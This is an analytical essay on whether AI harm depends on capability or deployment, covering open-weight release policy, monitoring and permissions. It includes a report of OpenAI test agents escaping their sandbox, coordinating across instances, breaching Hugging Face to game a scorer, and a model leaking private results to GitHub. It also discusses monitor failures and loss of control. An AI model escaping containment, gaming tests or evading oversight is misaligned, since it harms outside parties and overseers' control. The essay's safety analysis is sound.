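A group that included Narayanan and Kapoor applied this idea to models that anyone can download. It found a low marginal risk from automated searches for software flaws and a substantial one from sexual images made without consent. The first result was about the models of that time. Because marginal risk can change with capability, anyone assessing a model with the cyber abilities of OpenAI's Astra would have to repeat the comparison.

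Marginal risk also has a weakness as a rule for releasing models. If each new model is allowed to raise the success rate of attacks by 10% compared with the models already available, ten successive releases could multiply that rate by 2.6, while each company could truthfully say its release made little difference.

### What the developer can find out

A developer that runs the model on its own servers can look at everything an account has done, not just the single conversation available to the model. Narayanan and Kapoor think this makes it much easier to detect misuse afterwards than to build a model that recognises it at once.

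Suppose, for illustration, that one in ten of an ordinary user's requests looks suspicious, compared with three in ten of an attacker's. A single suspicious request is weak evidence that a user is an attacker, but the pattern across many requests from the same account is much stronger evidence. If the developer investigates every account with at least 20 suspicious requests out of 100, it will investigate only about 0.2% of ordinary users and miss about 1% of attackers.

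Monitoring has limits too. If the service has a million ordinary users and 100 attackers, the developer will investigate about 2,000 innocent people to find 99 guilty ones, so someone has to review the accounts before closing them. Attackers can also spread their work over many accounts and may finish before anyone notices, although the risk of losing an account or being prosecuted could deter some of them. In 2024 Narayanan and Kapoor saw no reliable evidence of how well monitoring worked, because developers published so little about it.

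Developers can also vet people before giving them access. An attacker and a security tester might ask a model the same question, but an AI company can confirm that a customer is responsible for protecting a bank's network. This supplies some of the context missing from the phishing example.

Different kinds of access to one model could change the expected number of attacks as follows. The numbers are again invented, and 2% of the attempts that get past the safeguards succeed.

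| Who can use the model | Malicious attempts per year | Share that gets past the safeguards | Successful attacks per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few vetted security teams, with no refusals | 10 | 100% | 0.2 |
| The public, on the developer's servers | 10,000 | 1% | 2 |
| Anyone, as a download | 10,000 | 100% | 200 |

The model is equally capable in all three rows, but the number of attacks varies by a factor of 1,000. This is close to the strongest case for the view that danger depends on deployment. The vetted teams are the safest group even though they get the model without refusals, because hardly any of them want to attack anyone.

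### Giving defenders a head start

The main argument for restricting a model's most advanced cyber functions, as OpenAI did with Astra, is that finding software flaws can help attackers break in as well as help defenders fix the flaws before attackers find them.

Narayanan and Kapoor report that security researchers have long debated whether to build and share offensive tools, and have generally concluded that it's better for everyone to have such tools than for only attackers to have them. A restricted release is better still for defenders, at least for a while, because they get the tools first.

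Suppose a widely used program has 100 flaws that a new model can find. With a head start of three months, defenders find 80 of them, and users install the fixes for 60. When attackers get a similar model, they can exploit 40 flaws instead of 100. However, 20 of those 40 have fixes that users haven't installed, and these flaws are now easier to find because an attacker can compare the old version of the program with the corrected one. The head start therefore helps most where users install updates quickly, and would help much less with a device such as a hospital scanner that nobody has updated in six years.

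It would also help less against a biological weapon. A company can send a software update to millions of computers overnight, but it can't do that with a vaccine.

Deciding who counts as a defender is also difficult. If each approved organisation has a 0.1% chance per year of misusing its access or losing it to a thief, the yearly chance of at least one such failure is about 5% with 50 organisations and 63% with 1,000. A short list reduces this risk, but it leaves out small companies and public bodies, which may be the easiest targets.

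Restricted access may also make developers more willing to look for dangerous abilities. Narayanan and Kapoor feared that a developer would prefer not to find out that its model was good at hacking, because it couldn't prevent the misuse and would have to admit it was releasing the model anyway. So they wanted outsiders to lead such tests. OpenAI tested Astra's hacking ability and published alarming results, but it could also limit access to the relevant functions, so it wasn't in the position they described. A developer whose business depends on letting people download its models has fewer such options.

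### Open weights

"Open weights" means that anyone can download a model's weights. Khawam (2026) writes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control once they publish the weights. They can't close the accounts of people who run the model on their own computers. According to *Security Stress Test*, by the testing organisation FAR.AI, developers also can't repair downloaded copies, so a trick for getting past the safeguards keeps working indefinitely.

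Suppose somebody discovers such a trick, and it causes 20 successful attacks a year. A company that runs the model on its own servers might block the trick within a week, after less than one attack on average. If people instead download the model and use it for three years, the same trick leads to about 60 attacks.

Open weights don't remove every outside defence. Email scanners work just as well against emails written with a downloaded model. Narayanan and Kapoor also propose that anyone who hosts a model for others, whether open or closed, be required to monitor and report misuse. This rule would cover people who rent access to an open model, but not those who run it themselves.

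The Chinese company DeepSeek became well known partly by letting people download its models. On 3 December 2026 it published a policy that sets conditions for making future models downloadable. The policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (刘, 2026) reports that DeepSeek attributes these risks to a model's propensities, resources and deployment environment as well as its capability. The company distinguishes a model that can deceive people from one that also tends to.

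DeepSeek assesses downloads separately from use through its website or its API (the connection that lets other programs use the model). According to Exame's *IA chinesa pode barrar o download de suas tecnologias mais avançadas* (2026), approval for the website or API doesn't automatically allow the company to publish the weights. The same model could therefore be acceptable on DeepSeek's servers but too dangerous to release for download.

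For downloads, Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026) describes three levels:

- **L1:** The model is less capable than the strongest open-weight model. DeepSeek may publish the weights after the usual safety assessment.
- **L2:** The model equals or exceeds the strongest open-weight model, but not the leading models that companies keep on their own servers. DeepSeek must compare the risks with its "red lines", reduce them, and get approval from a new ethics committee.
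- **L3:** The model equals or exceeds those leading models. DeepSeek may publish the weights only if the remaining risk is below the red lines by a sufficient margin, with a written internal record. The committee must approve this too.

At L2, DeepSeek also considers releasing the weights in stages, according to IT之家's *DeepSeek 发布开源 AI 风险管控文件*. 凤凰网's *DeepSeek发布AI系统性风险管理政策 明确高风险模型开源红线* (2026) says that if the remaining risk is unacceptable, the company can pause the release, switch to another version of the model or remove the dangerous capability.

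The levels apply to each kind of risk separately, so a model could be L1 for biology and L3 for cyberattacks. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) adds that DeepSeek must test models intended for download without the safeguards that protect its online service. That is sensible, because the downloaded model won't have them either, but it is only a minimum. Someone with the weights can train the model further until it stops refusing, so a realistic test should also allow for that.

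The boundary between L1 and L2 works like a test of marginal risk. If people can already download something better, one more model probably adds little risk. But the boundary moves whenever someone publishes the weights of a stronger model. Suppose the best open model scores 60 on a test of cyber ability, and the best closed model scores 80. A DeepSeek model that scores 70 is then L2. If a competitor publishes the weights of a model that scores 75, DeepSeek's model becomes L1 without having changed. A moving boundary is reasonable for a single decision, but over many releases it allows the same gradual increase as the rule about adding a tenth each time.

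The red lines could prevent that if they stayed fixed. *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността*, an article on the Bulgarian news site Actualno, reports that DeepSeek says the lines rest mainly on expert judgement and on an international discussion that has only just begun. The ethics committee has at least seven members from DeepSeek's management, product, legal, security and other teams, and it invites outside experts when it considers this necessary. The margin that justifies publishing an L3 model will be in an internal record, so an outsider would find it hard to tell whether the decision was made carefully or for convenience.

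Even so, the policy is more than many developers have offered. The Actualno article cites an analysis by the research firm SemiAnalysis, which found published safety test results for only 3.6% (about 31) of 857 models from nine leading Chinese AI companies. The article also reports that Alibaba and Tencent had recently released advanced models with reduced offensive cyber abilities. When people can download a model, reducing its abilities has an advantage over filters because the reduction is in the weights they receive.

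DeepSeek says it remains committed to open weights, which it thinks promote research, make AI more transparent and strengthen society's defences. The argument about defence is serious, because a small hospital that no AI company would put on a list of approved defenders can download an open model and check its own network. Whether this benefit outweighs the help to attackers depends on the kind of harm. It may well do so for common software flaws, which the hospital can fix once it finds them, but it's hard to see how a hospital could protect itself against a new pathogen in the same way.

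### Access that the developer didn't choose

People who think that danger comes from capability can accept every number in the table of attacks and still object that the developer doesn't control which row applies. Someone may steal the weights, the safeguards may fail, or another company may publish an equally capable model.

Theft can matter more than the deployment the developer intended. Suppose there is a 5% chance that someone steals the weights and posts them online at the start of the year. A posted model leads to 200 attacks a year, so the risk of theft adds about ten expected attacks, compared with two from the public service and 0.2 from the vetted teams. Most of the expected harm would then come from a kind of access the developer had rejected, and further limiting the official users would barely reduce it. To cut the expected attacks from theft to 0.2, the developer would have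 to reduce the chance of theft to 0.1%.

This helps explain why, as METR found, company safety policies treat weight security and deployment safeguards as separate elements. A thief may also keep the weights. A foreign intelligence service would make far fewer attempts than the general public, but a larger share of them would probably succeed.

A failed safeguard has a smaller effect in this example. If a new jailbreak lets 10% of malicious attempts through instead of 1%, the public service leads to attacks at a rate of 20 a year until the developer blocks the jailbreak. That rate is still a tenth of the rate for the download.

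If another company publishes a comparable model, the restrictions stop preventing attacks because attackers can switch to that model. In the example, keeping the model on the developer's servers prevents 198 attacks a year. If a comparable open model appears after three months, the restriction will have prevented about 50 attacks, and if it takes a year, all 198. DeepSeek's L2 exists only because the best open model is less capable than the best closed one. If they were equally capable, every model would be either L1 or L3.

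Restricting access can still have a lasting benefit if defenders use the time to fix flaws. Suppose they fix enough in those three months to halve the success rate of later attacks. The open model then leads to 100 successful attacks a year instead of 200, and the benefit continues for as long as attackers depend on the remaining flaws. If nobody fixes anything, the restriction only postpones the attacks.

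Access still matters despite the objection, since theft and publication do their harm by changing who has access. But the objection does show that a developer should consider the worst access that is reasonably likely, not just the access it plans to give. Capability limits how much harm that access can do. If only one assisted attempt in 50,000 succeeded, instead of one in 50, even the download would lead to 0.2 attacks a year.

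### Limiting what an agent may do

The most important restrictions on an agent may be on what it can do rather than on who uses it. The example of the small company with the bill-paying assistant can show how the limits Stix and colleagues propose on settings, affordances and permissions would work.

The owner would first ask whether the setting is high-stakes. Critical infrastructure, the military and AI research would count, but a small firm's invoices wouldn't. She would also ask whether a failure could spread to other systems. For example, if the assistant emptied the account on payday, the payroll software would fail next.

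She would then ask whether the assistant needs each affordance. It needs some connection to the bank, but a full login would also let it add new payees, apply for a loan or close the account. Stix and colleagues recommend listing everything an affordance makes possible and then limiting it through permissions. This follows least privilege, an old rule of computer security that a program should have only the access it needs for its task. The owner could let the assistant pay existing suppliers up to $5,000 but not change their account numbers. A fraudster who emailed about a "new account" could then not redirect the payments, even if the assistant believed him.

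The main attraction of restricting access is that it works without anyone knowing exactly what the assistant is capable of, but capability still matters. Stix and colleagues warn that highly advanced systems might manipulate poorly informed users into giving them more affordances or permissions. The owner's restrictions would constrain an assistant much less if it could talk her into handing over the full login, so such limits are weakest against the most capable systems.

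People may also remove the limits without being manipulated. Stix and colleagues expect growing economic and strategic pressure to use AI systems in more complex and important settings, with broader affordances and permissions. Suppose the small company receives 200 invoices a year for $50,000 each, and the owner spends six minutes checking and signing each one. Letting the assistant pay them alone would save her 20 hours a year. If one such payment in 100,000 went to a fraudster, her expected loss would be only $100 a year, so removing the signature requirement would be a good decision for her.

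The same reasoning is more dangerous when other people bear the loss. An electricity company saves its operators' wages if it lets an agent control the network without their approval, but its customers suffer most of the harm from a blackout. After years without an accident, the operators would look even more like a waste of money, although their checks on the agent's decisions might be the only reason there were none.

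Stix and colleagues think society will probably drift into a "state of vulnerability", in which advanced AI systems already have, or could acquire, enough capability, resources and permissions to cause a loss of control, and only a trigger is missing. The trigger could be misalignment, meaning that a system pursues goals its operators didn't intend, or an ordinary malfunction. Solving alignment therefore wouldn't be enough, because malfunctions would still happen occasionally. Stix and colleagues conclude that society is very likely to face a loss-of-control threat eventually, and they recommend rules on acceptable deployments, constant monitoring and emergency plans to keep a trigger from leading to a loss of control.

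They give no probabilities, and their conclusion about what happens "eventually" depends on the yearly chance of a trigger not falling quickly. If that chance stays at 1%, the chance of at least one trigger is 63% over a century and keeps rising towards certainty. If it starts at 1% but better engineering and tighter permissions halve it every decade, the total never goes above about 18%. Pressure to widen permissions is one reason the yearly chance might not fall quickly.

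## Harm during testing and internal use

The owner of the small company can limit her assistant because she knows it's running and what she has connected it to. A model that runs only on its developer's computers can still hurt people outside, though people often assume it can't. Such a model has no customers, but N in the harm formula also counts running agents, and a developer may start tens of thousands of them for a single test.

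### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could exploit software flaws, and it intended the agents to have no internet access. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the agents escaped the test environment and, between 11 and 13 July, broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The main model involved was a research model that OpenAI had built for internal use and never planned to release, but GPT-5.6 Sol, a released model, also took part. Both ran with fewer safeguards than OpenAI's customers get.

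The agents ran their own code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained some private data, along with credentials for the company's messaging platform. Sol's agents copied private test material into a public dataset. Agents also broke into a customer's application at Modal, another cloud company, and gained control of a cluster of OpenAI's research computers. OpenAI says that none of this affected its customers' data or its products. It gives no estimate of the cost.

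Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did. It disclosed the attack on 16 July and reported it to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July, and its staff made the connection the next day. A team at OpenAI had already seen an agent with forbidden internet access in late May, more than six weeks before the break-in. On 5 July, managers handled a related security problem but didn't understand how serious it was. They fixed the flaws they knew about, and the tests resumed.

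Two people from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, then spent six days at OpenAI examining what the agents had done. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack, out of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had started.

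Many of the agents that communicated had been given tasks that were unintentionally impossible. The investigators concluded that the attack seemed mainly aimed at learning how the automatic scorer worked so that agents could cheat it. OpenAI puts more weight on attempts to look up the solutions. Both accounts describe agents trying to cheat on a test, without any intent to damage Hugging Face. OpenAI adds that the attack couldn't have improved the agents' scores, because many agents already had the answer they needed and the scorer didn't make the further check they were worried about.

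The investigators had over a thousand very long transcripts and left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they say were often unreliable. About 7% of the transcripts they evaluated also contained small falsifications that the agents made. The counts are therefore approximate, but these problems are too small to cast doubt on whether the attack happened or which company's agents carried it out.

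### Other developers and other internal models

Anthropic had this problem too. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026) covered the company's disclosure on 30 July that three of its models, one of them internal, had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations, the earliest in April. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* describes a series of reports of misbehaviour from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

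A model can also break its instructions while staff use it for ordinary work. NDTV Profit's *AI Breaking Free?* reports that an experimental OpenAI model, built to work alone for long periods, posted to public pages on the code-sharing site GitHub although its instructions limited it to Slack, a workplace chat service. The post contained test results that OpenAI wanted to keep private. OpenAI paused internal deployment of the model, rebuilt its safeguards and later resumed limited use. OpenAI explained that each of the model's steps could look acceptable on its own while the whole sequence led to something nobody would have approved.

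### What each side can learn from July

The break-in shows that an unreleased model can cause harm. Hugging Face wasn't a customer of the research model and didn't know it existed. People who think danger comes from deployment therefore have to mean a model's exposure to outside systems, not its release.

They have a strong case with that meaning. The same model couldn't have reached Hugging Face from a computer with no connection to anything else. After the incident, OpenAI built a test to measure how likely a model is to compromise infrastructure during this kind of evaluation. OpenAI found that the instructions and software surrounding a model in the public version of ChatGPT can make such a compromise more than 100 times less likely. OpenAI also had a system that monitors models' written reasoning, but it wasn't running on these evaluations. OpenAI says the current version would have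 alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in.

Both results come from OpenAI, and METR's investigators didn't check them because confirming the company's claims was outside their remit. OpenAI also improved its monitors using what it learned from the incident, so the monitors would be expected to do well at catching the same behaviour again.

When there are many agents, even a hundredfold reduction in each one's chance of trying to get out may also be too little to prevent an attempt. If 20,000 agents each have a 1% chance of trying, about 200 will try. If better safeguards cut that chance to 0.01%, about two will try, and the chance that at least one does is still 86%. In July, a single agent set up the main channel the others used, and over 50 had joined it within a few hours. Safeguards that work on each agent separately therefore need to be combined with measures that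 stop one agent from recruiting the rest.

The capability side can point out that OpenAI had planned for no exposure, and that the agents created it themselves. Attacking Hugging Face was what Sharkey and colleagues call a reachable capability, because the agents could do it only after gaining access they didn't start with. A less capable model in the same environment would not have attacked Hugging Face, however poor OpenAI's containment was. A developer normally decides how many opportunities for harm a system gets, but a sufficiently capable system can create more.

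Harm also depends on what a model tends to do. OpenAI says that models before the experimental one that posted to GitHub "would simply stop and return to the user" when they hit the limits of a test environment. It calls the main model in the July incident highly persistent. But some agents read about the attack and declined to join, which suggests that ability and opportunity together didn't determine what an agent would do.

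The harm in this incident came from a pre-release test, which is a problem for anyone who wants to rely on such tests for safety. OpenAI had reduced the safeguards to measure what its models could do. Switching off refusals makes sense, because testers learn little about how well a model can attack if it refuses to try. But that reason doesn't apply to an alarm that alerts a security engineer when an agent reaches the internet, since the alarm doesn't interfere with the measurement.

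### Danger below the Critical level

OpenAI first rated a model Critical in September, with Astra, so neither of the models behind the break-in had that rating in July. OpenAI didn't state their ratings in its account of the incident. Sol was probably rated High, because OpenAI had already released a model with High safeguards in February. The research model may not have had a rating.

The break-in suggests that a model can seriously harm an outside company before it reaches the highest threshold. Supporters of thresholds could fairly reply that OpenAI's levels concern severe harm, such as thousands of deaths, and that the break-in was nowhere near that. The incident is therefore not evidence that a catastrophe was possible below the Critical level.

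It's also possible that the research model had already reached the Critical threshold and nobody had noticed. The agents found and exploited previously unknown flaws without human help, which is part of the definition of Critical. But the definition also requires many well-protected critical systems as targets, and it's doubtful that Hugging Face's servers would count. If the model was Critical, OpenAI had set a sensible threshold but applied it too late.

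OpenAI's rules left a gap in either case. At the High level, the safeguards against a model's own misbehaviour apply before large-scale internal use, but it isn't obvious that an evaluation counts as use, even one with tens of thousands of agents. OpenAI has since narrowed this gap. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*, the company now monitors all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which a model at least as capable as Sol uses tools. Staff should receive an alert within 30 minutes of a concern. If they can't show within another 30 minutes that one of the most serious alerts is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the work.

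This rule applies only to a model that meets a capability threshold and has access to tools. The threshold is well below Critical.

### OpenAI's three stages

OpenAI's 18 November post, *Managing frontier AI risk*, applies the same idea to a model's whole lifecycle. It divides the lifecycle into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and the model's access usually widens from one stage to the next.

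| Stage | What the model can reach | Main protection |
|---|---|---|
| Research | A closed environment with stored copies of web pages | Isolation |
| Internal deployment | More of the internet, and the company's messages, code and computer systems if staff connect them | Alignment tests and close monitoring |
| External deployment | Whatever customers connect it to | Measures against misuse and misalignment at scale |

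Internal use carries risks that testing in a closed environment doesn't, even if the model hasn't changed. According to IT之家, OpenAI says its staff can give a model access to Slack, the company's code and its internal infrastructure, so at this stage the company relies more on alignment and real-time monitoring. It watches particularly for models that get around restrictions or send sensitive data to unauthorised places. A model that behaved safely in a closed environment may behave differently with an employee's access, so OpenAI reviews it again before internal use.

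Access alone would be a poor measure of a model's danger during research, when access is supposed to be minimal. On 20 September, two months after the break-in, another OpenAI research model got limited internet access during training. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. It now trains frontier models without live internet access, but Engadget reports that the agents OpenAI used to test the new defences still found ways out, which the company says it has fixed. A model that is better at escaping therefore needs more isolation.

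Judging a model's danger by capability alone would make it pointless to separate testing from internal deployment, since a model is about as capable the day before internal deployment as the day after. It would also lead to the wrong precautions. When a model is in a closed environment, OpenAI mainly has to keep it from escaping. Once an engineer has connected that model to the company's code, it could do damage without escaping.

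### What the law requires

Companies can voluntarily follow the EU's Code of Practice to show that they meet the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models. Following it involves assessing systemic risks throughout a model's life, including during development. OpenAI says in its *Frontier Governance Framework* that its risk assessment "may take place" during development as well as after deployment. The framework counts evading a developer's controls as a form of loss of control, which fits what happened in July. The AI Act only arguably covers internal systems, so it may not apply to a research model that no one intends to sell.

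California's SB 53 explicitly mentions internal use. According to Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why*, the law requires large developers to describe how they assess and manage catastrophic risk from using their own models. Before using a model "extensively internally", they must review whether their precautions are adequate. They must also report on these risks to the state's emergency services office, normally every three months.

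These are mainly duties to write things down. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, an advocacy group, told Transformer that the laws set no minimum standard for companies' safety practices. The reports aren't public, because legislators dropped the publication requirement after companies objected. A single adviser reviews the risk assessments, and the state can't order a company to change anything based on them.

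New York's RAISE Act has nearly the same wording on internal use. Illinois will require outside audits from January 2028, but the auditors will check whether a company follows its own safety plan, not whether the plan is adequate. OpenAI apparently wouldn't have had to report the break-in under any of the three laws.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November under older, more general law, for creating a public nuisance and for unfair business practices. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), his office called the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI had tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. This argument depends on both the models' capability and their deployment, since the complaint is about the combination rather than either one alone. An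 OpenAI spokesperson told CBS News, in *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, that the suit singles the company out for a problem every major laboratory has identified.

### What outsiders still can't find out

Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026) reports that some evaluators argue a review just before release comes too late, because it can miss what a model did during training or internal use. Even METR's review of the July incident mostly covered a single week, and it left out the earlier misbehaviour in training and the changes OpenAI planned to make.

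METR has since called for fuller investigations, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR wants investigators to establish which models took part, under what conditions and with which safeguards on. They would then try to trace the behaviour to particular training runs and judge whether the developer's planned fixes would remove the cause. METR acknowledges that this could take weeks or months.

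In November OpenAI signed agreements with METR and three other organisations to assess its models during training and internal use. Apollo Research will examine whether models have tried to undermine OpenAI's controls during use by staff. OpenAI limits Apollo to agreed models, periods and questions, and can withhold information for reasons such as security or intellectual property. It has promised not to hide findings just because they are unfavourable. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September.

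More access could also reveal how many tasks OpenAI's agents carry out, which is needed to calculate how often incidents happen. Bonta says the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 known incidents at OpenAI. That would be one incident in every 1,250 tasks if the agents had carried out 100,000 tasks in that time, or one in 1.25 million if they had carried out 100 million.

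## When capability depends on how the system is run

The software around a model can make it far less likely to attack anything, as OpenAI found after the July break-in. It can also change what the model is able to do. This makes it hard to divide harm between capability and deployment, because the division only works if you can change one without changing the other. In the formula H = N × a × s × L, the chance of harm s depends on how good a system is at a task, which depends partly on the tools, time and computation people give it.

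### The ceiling and the part within reach

Sharkey and colleagues use the term "absolute capabilities" for everything a system could do given any affordances. Stix and colleagues call this upper limit a capability ceiling in *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025). How close a system gets to the ceiling depends partly on its affordances.

A model's success rate on a task can depend on its tools, the amount of computation it uses, and its harness, which is the software that manages its memory, tools and repeated attempts. The model's ceiling on the task is its highest success rate across all possible combinations of these. A test measures the success rate for one combination, so it can show that the ceiling is at least that high, but it can't rule out a higher one.

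Taken literally, this ceiling is too high to be useful. "Any affordances" would include access to a better model, so a weak chatbot that can forward its questions to Astra would have the same ceiling as Astra. A more practical ceiling is the best result someone could get with the tools and money they might realistically have. This ceiling is higher for an intelligence service than for a teenager, and it rises when computing gets cheaper, so it depends partly on deployment.

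Sharkey and colleagues describe absolute capabilities and affordances as "orthogonal", and they want more auditing as either increases. But they also treat prompts and any databases a model consults as parts of the system that change its capabilities. In their example, a model that can't hack may become able to if its standing instructions include documentation for hacking software. So a customer who writes those instructions changes the system's capability while deploying it.

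### GPT-6 Astra with two kinds of memory

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple puzzle games in which an agent must work out the rules and the goal without instructions. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, ran Astra with two harnesses and reported the results in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

The Standard harness is the same for every company's models. It supplies all the information needed to solve each game, but Astra has to decide what to write in its notes for later turns. The Provider Adapter harness uses memory features that OpenAI designed. It keeps Astra's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and summarises the conversation when it gets long (compaction).

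| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

Raising Astra's reasoning effort from low to maximum adds 45 points to its score with the Standard harness but less than one point with OpenAI's, so the benefit of extra reasoning depends on the harness. The gain with OpenAI's harness is small partly because scores can't go above 100%. Oddly, with the Standard harness, Astra did better with no reasoning than with a little. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 34 points higher with no reasoning in OpenAI's harness than with maximum reasoning in the Standard one.

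OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) explains why memory matters. The official harness at the time discarded a model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each turn. It also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI trains its models to work with their earlier reasoning still available.

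Neither score therefore measures Astra's capability alone. The 62.7% also reflects how well Astra copes with a kind of memory it wasn't trained for, and the 99.9% also reflects OpenAI's engineering. Nor does the 99.9% show the limit of Astra's capability, since it is about as high as the test can go.

ARC Prize reasonably uses the Standard harness to compare companies on equal terms. For estimating harm, I think the other harness is the better guide, because OpenAI uses the same two memory settings in ChatGPT and in Codex, its coding product. If a regulator had set a threshold of 80%, Astra would have been below it on one harness and above it on the other.

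ARC Prize also tried a third harness, in which Astra could run its own code. For a maze game with guards, Astra wrote a program to solve the maze, then others to handle combat and moving patrols. ARC Prize treats the results as the combined performance of the model and its tools. This is close to Sharkey and colleagues' idea of a reachable capability, since Astra started with a place to run code and made the other tools itself.

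### Cyberattacks with a larger budget

An inference budget is the amount of computation a system may use on a task while running. Testers often measure it in tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has measured how the budget affects a system's attacks on simulated company networks, which AISI calls cyber ranges.

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* includes results on The Last Ones, a 32-step cyber range that AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. In runs of up to 100 million tokens, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 completed an average of 16 steps. Mythos Preview, also from Anthropic, averaged 22 and finished the whole attack in 3 of 10 runs. Mythos Preview's performance was still improving at the token limit, so a larger budget would probably have produced a higher score.

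Weaker models get less from extra tokens. In AISI's chart, as The Decoder describes it, older models such as GPT-4o level off early, while the newest climb steeply after the first million tokens. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) analysed five models on this range and found that three were still improving at 100 million tokens. Of the other two, Claude Sonnet 4.5 seems to have got stuck at a low level, while a later version of Mythos Preview levelled off at a high one.

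These ranges have no active defenders, and setting off alarms carries no penalty. On a defended network, a longer attack would give defenders more time to notice it, so extra tokens might help less.

AISI and the security company Irregular found a similar effect on shorter hacking tasks. According to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, about 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only after the token budget rose from 10 million to 50 million. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate.

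AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. If each doubling of the token budget added the same amount, the gain would be about 5.4 points per doubling, and the model would succeed about 17.5% of the time with 10 million. If a company had set its threshold at 20%, the model would be below it when tested with 10 million tokens but above it with 50 million. Cost wouldn't stop many attackers from using the larger budget, because AISI's runs at 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and always less than $60.

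An attacker could also split the budget for one long run into 25 short ones. If the short runs were independent, at least one would succeed 72% of the time, compared with 30% for the long run. McFadyen and colleagues compared one long run with ten short ones that shared the same budget, though not on hacking tasks. Splitting the budget raised the average success rate from 42% to 61% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult academic questions. On mathematics and software tasks it helped far less, and only when the total budget was large, probably because a short run ends before the model has made enough progress. I expect a network attack to be more like the software tasks.

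More computation doesn't help with everything. McFadyen and colleagues compared the budgets that testers usually allow with much larger ones, averaging over six models:

| Test | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
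| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
| HealthBench Hard (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

The FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems, so one extra solution adds more than eight percentage points. The scoring was also generous compared with ordinary use. McFadyen and colleagues let the models submit many answers and counted a run as successful if any answer was right, even when the model couldn't identify the correct one.

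Repeated attempts help more when the attacker can check the result. Letting a model answer repeatedly raised its score on Humanity's Last Exam by 9.3 points without feedback and by 25.2 points when it was told whether each answer was correct. A hacker gets this feedback from the attempt itself, because a break-in either works or doesn't, but someone designing a pathogen would need a laboratory to get it.

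### Improvements added after training

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson et al., 2023) reviewed techniques such as giving a model tools or better prompts, and estimated how much extra training computation would have produced the same improvement. For most techniques, matching the gain would have taken more than five times as much training computation. The models in that review are now obsolete, so its figures are of little use for judging current ones.

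More recently, in its July experiment, OpenAI raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public ARC-AGI-3 games from 13.3% to 38.3% by switching on retained reasoning and compaction, and the model produced only a sixth as many output tokens. An improvement after training can therefore make a system cheaper to run as well as more capable. OpenAI had an interest in showing that its model was better than its published score, but ARC Prize also found a large effect in its own tests of Astra.

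Developers also keep training models that they have already shown to testers. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a later version of Mythos Preview, tested under the same name, finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 runs, compared with 3 of 10 for the earlier version. With so few runs, the difference could easily be chance. AISI's count for GPT-5.5 also rose, from 2 of 10 runs in a result that The Decoder reported to 3 of 10 in AISI's later post. The later Mythos Preview also completed a second range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 runs, which is better evidence of improvement because no model had completed that range before.

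### Rules based on training computation

In *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (2025), Ord argued that computation spent at run time weakens rules based on training computation. Lawmakers in Europe and California set their thresholds on the assumption that the amount of training computation roughly indicates what a model can do. If customers can get the same improvement from letting a model work for longer as from more training, a model below the threshold may be able to do things that lawmakers expected only from models above it.

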